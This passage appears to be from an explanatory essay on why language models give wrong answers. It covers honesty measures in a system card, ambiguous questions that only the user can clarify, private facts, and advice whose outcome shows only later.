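Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports false facts separately from "input hallucinations", which are errors about the material given to the model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. Those measures include resisting false premises and pressure to give in, so they cover caving as well as first answers.

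### What only the user can supply

Some errors can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, though every sentence in it may be true.

If 70% of the people who type that question mean mobile phones and 30% mean landlines, a model that picks one meaning can satisfy at most 70% of them. Extra checkers can't raise that figure if they read the same question, because users who typed the same words need different answers. The model could cover both meanings or ask which one the user means. But, as Kalai and colleagues point out, tests that mark every response right or wrong give no credit for asking, so they discourage it just as they discourage "I don't know".

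Users also know private facts, such as which medicines they take, what their landlord agreed to on the phone, or that the guests for the pasta dinner are vegan. Memory and connected files can give the model some of these facts, but it learns the rest only if the user mentions them. For example, no web search could have found the symptoms that participants left out in Bean's medical trial.

Other answers prove right or wrong only later. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to tighten a valve on a leaking boiler. The advice may agree with the manual and pass every check, but the boiler may still leak the next morning because the fault was somewhere else. No check made before the answer appears can use that result. The owner can report it to the model, but owners whose boilers have stopped leaking have little reason to report back. A developer who collected such reports would therefore hear mostly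 about failures.
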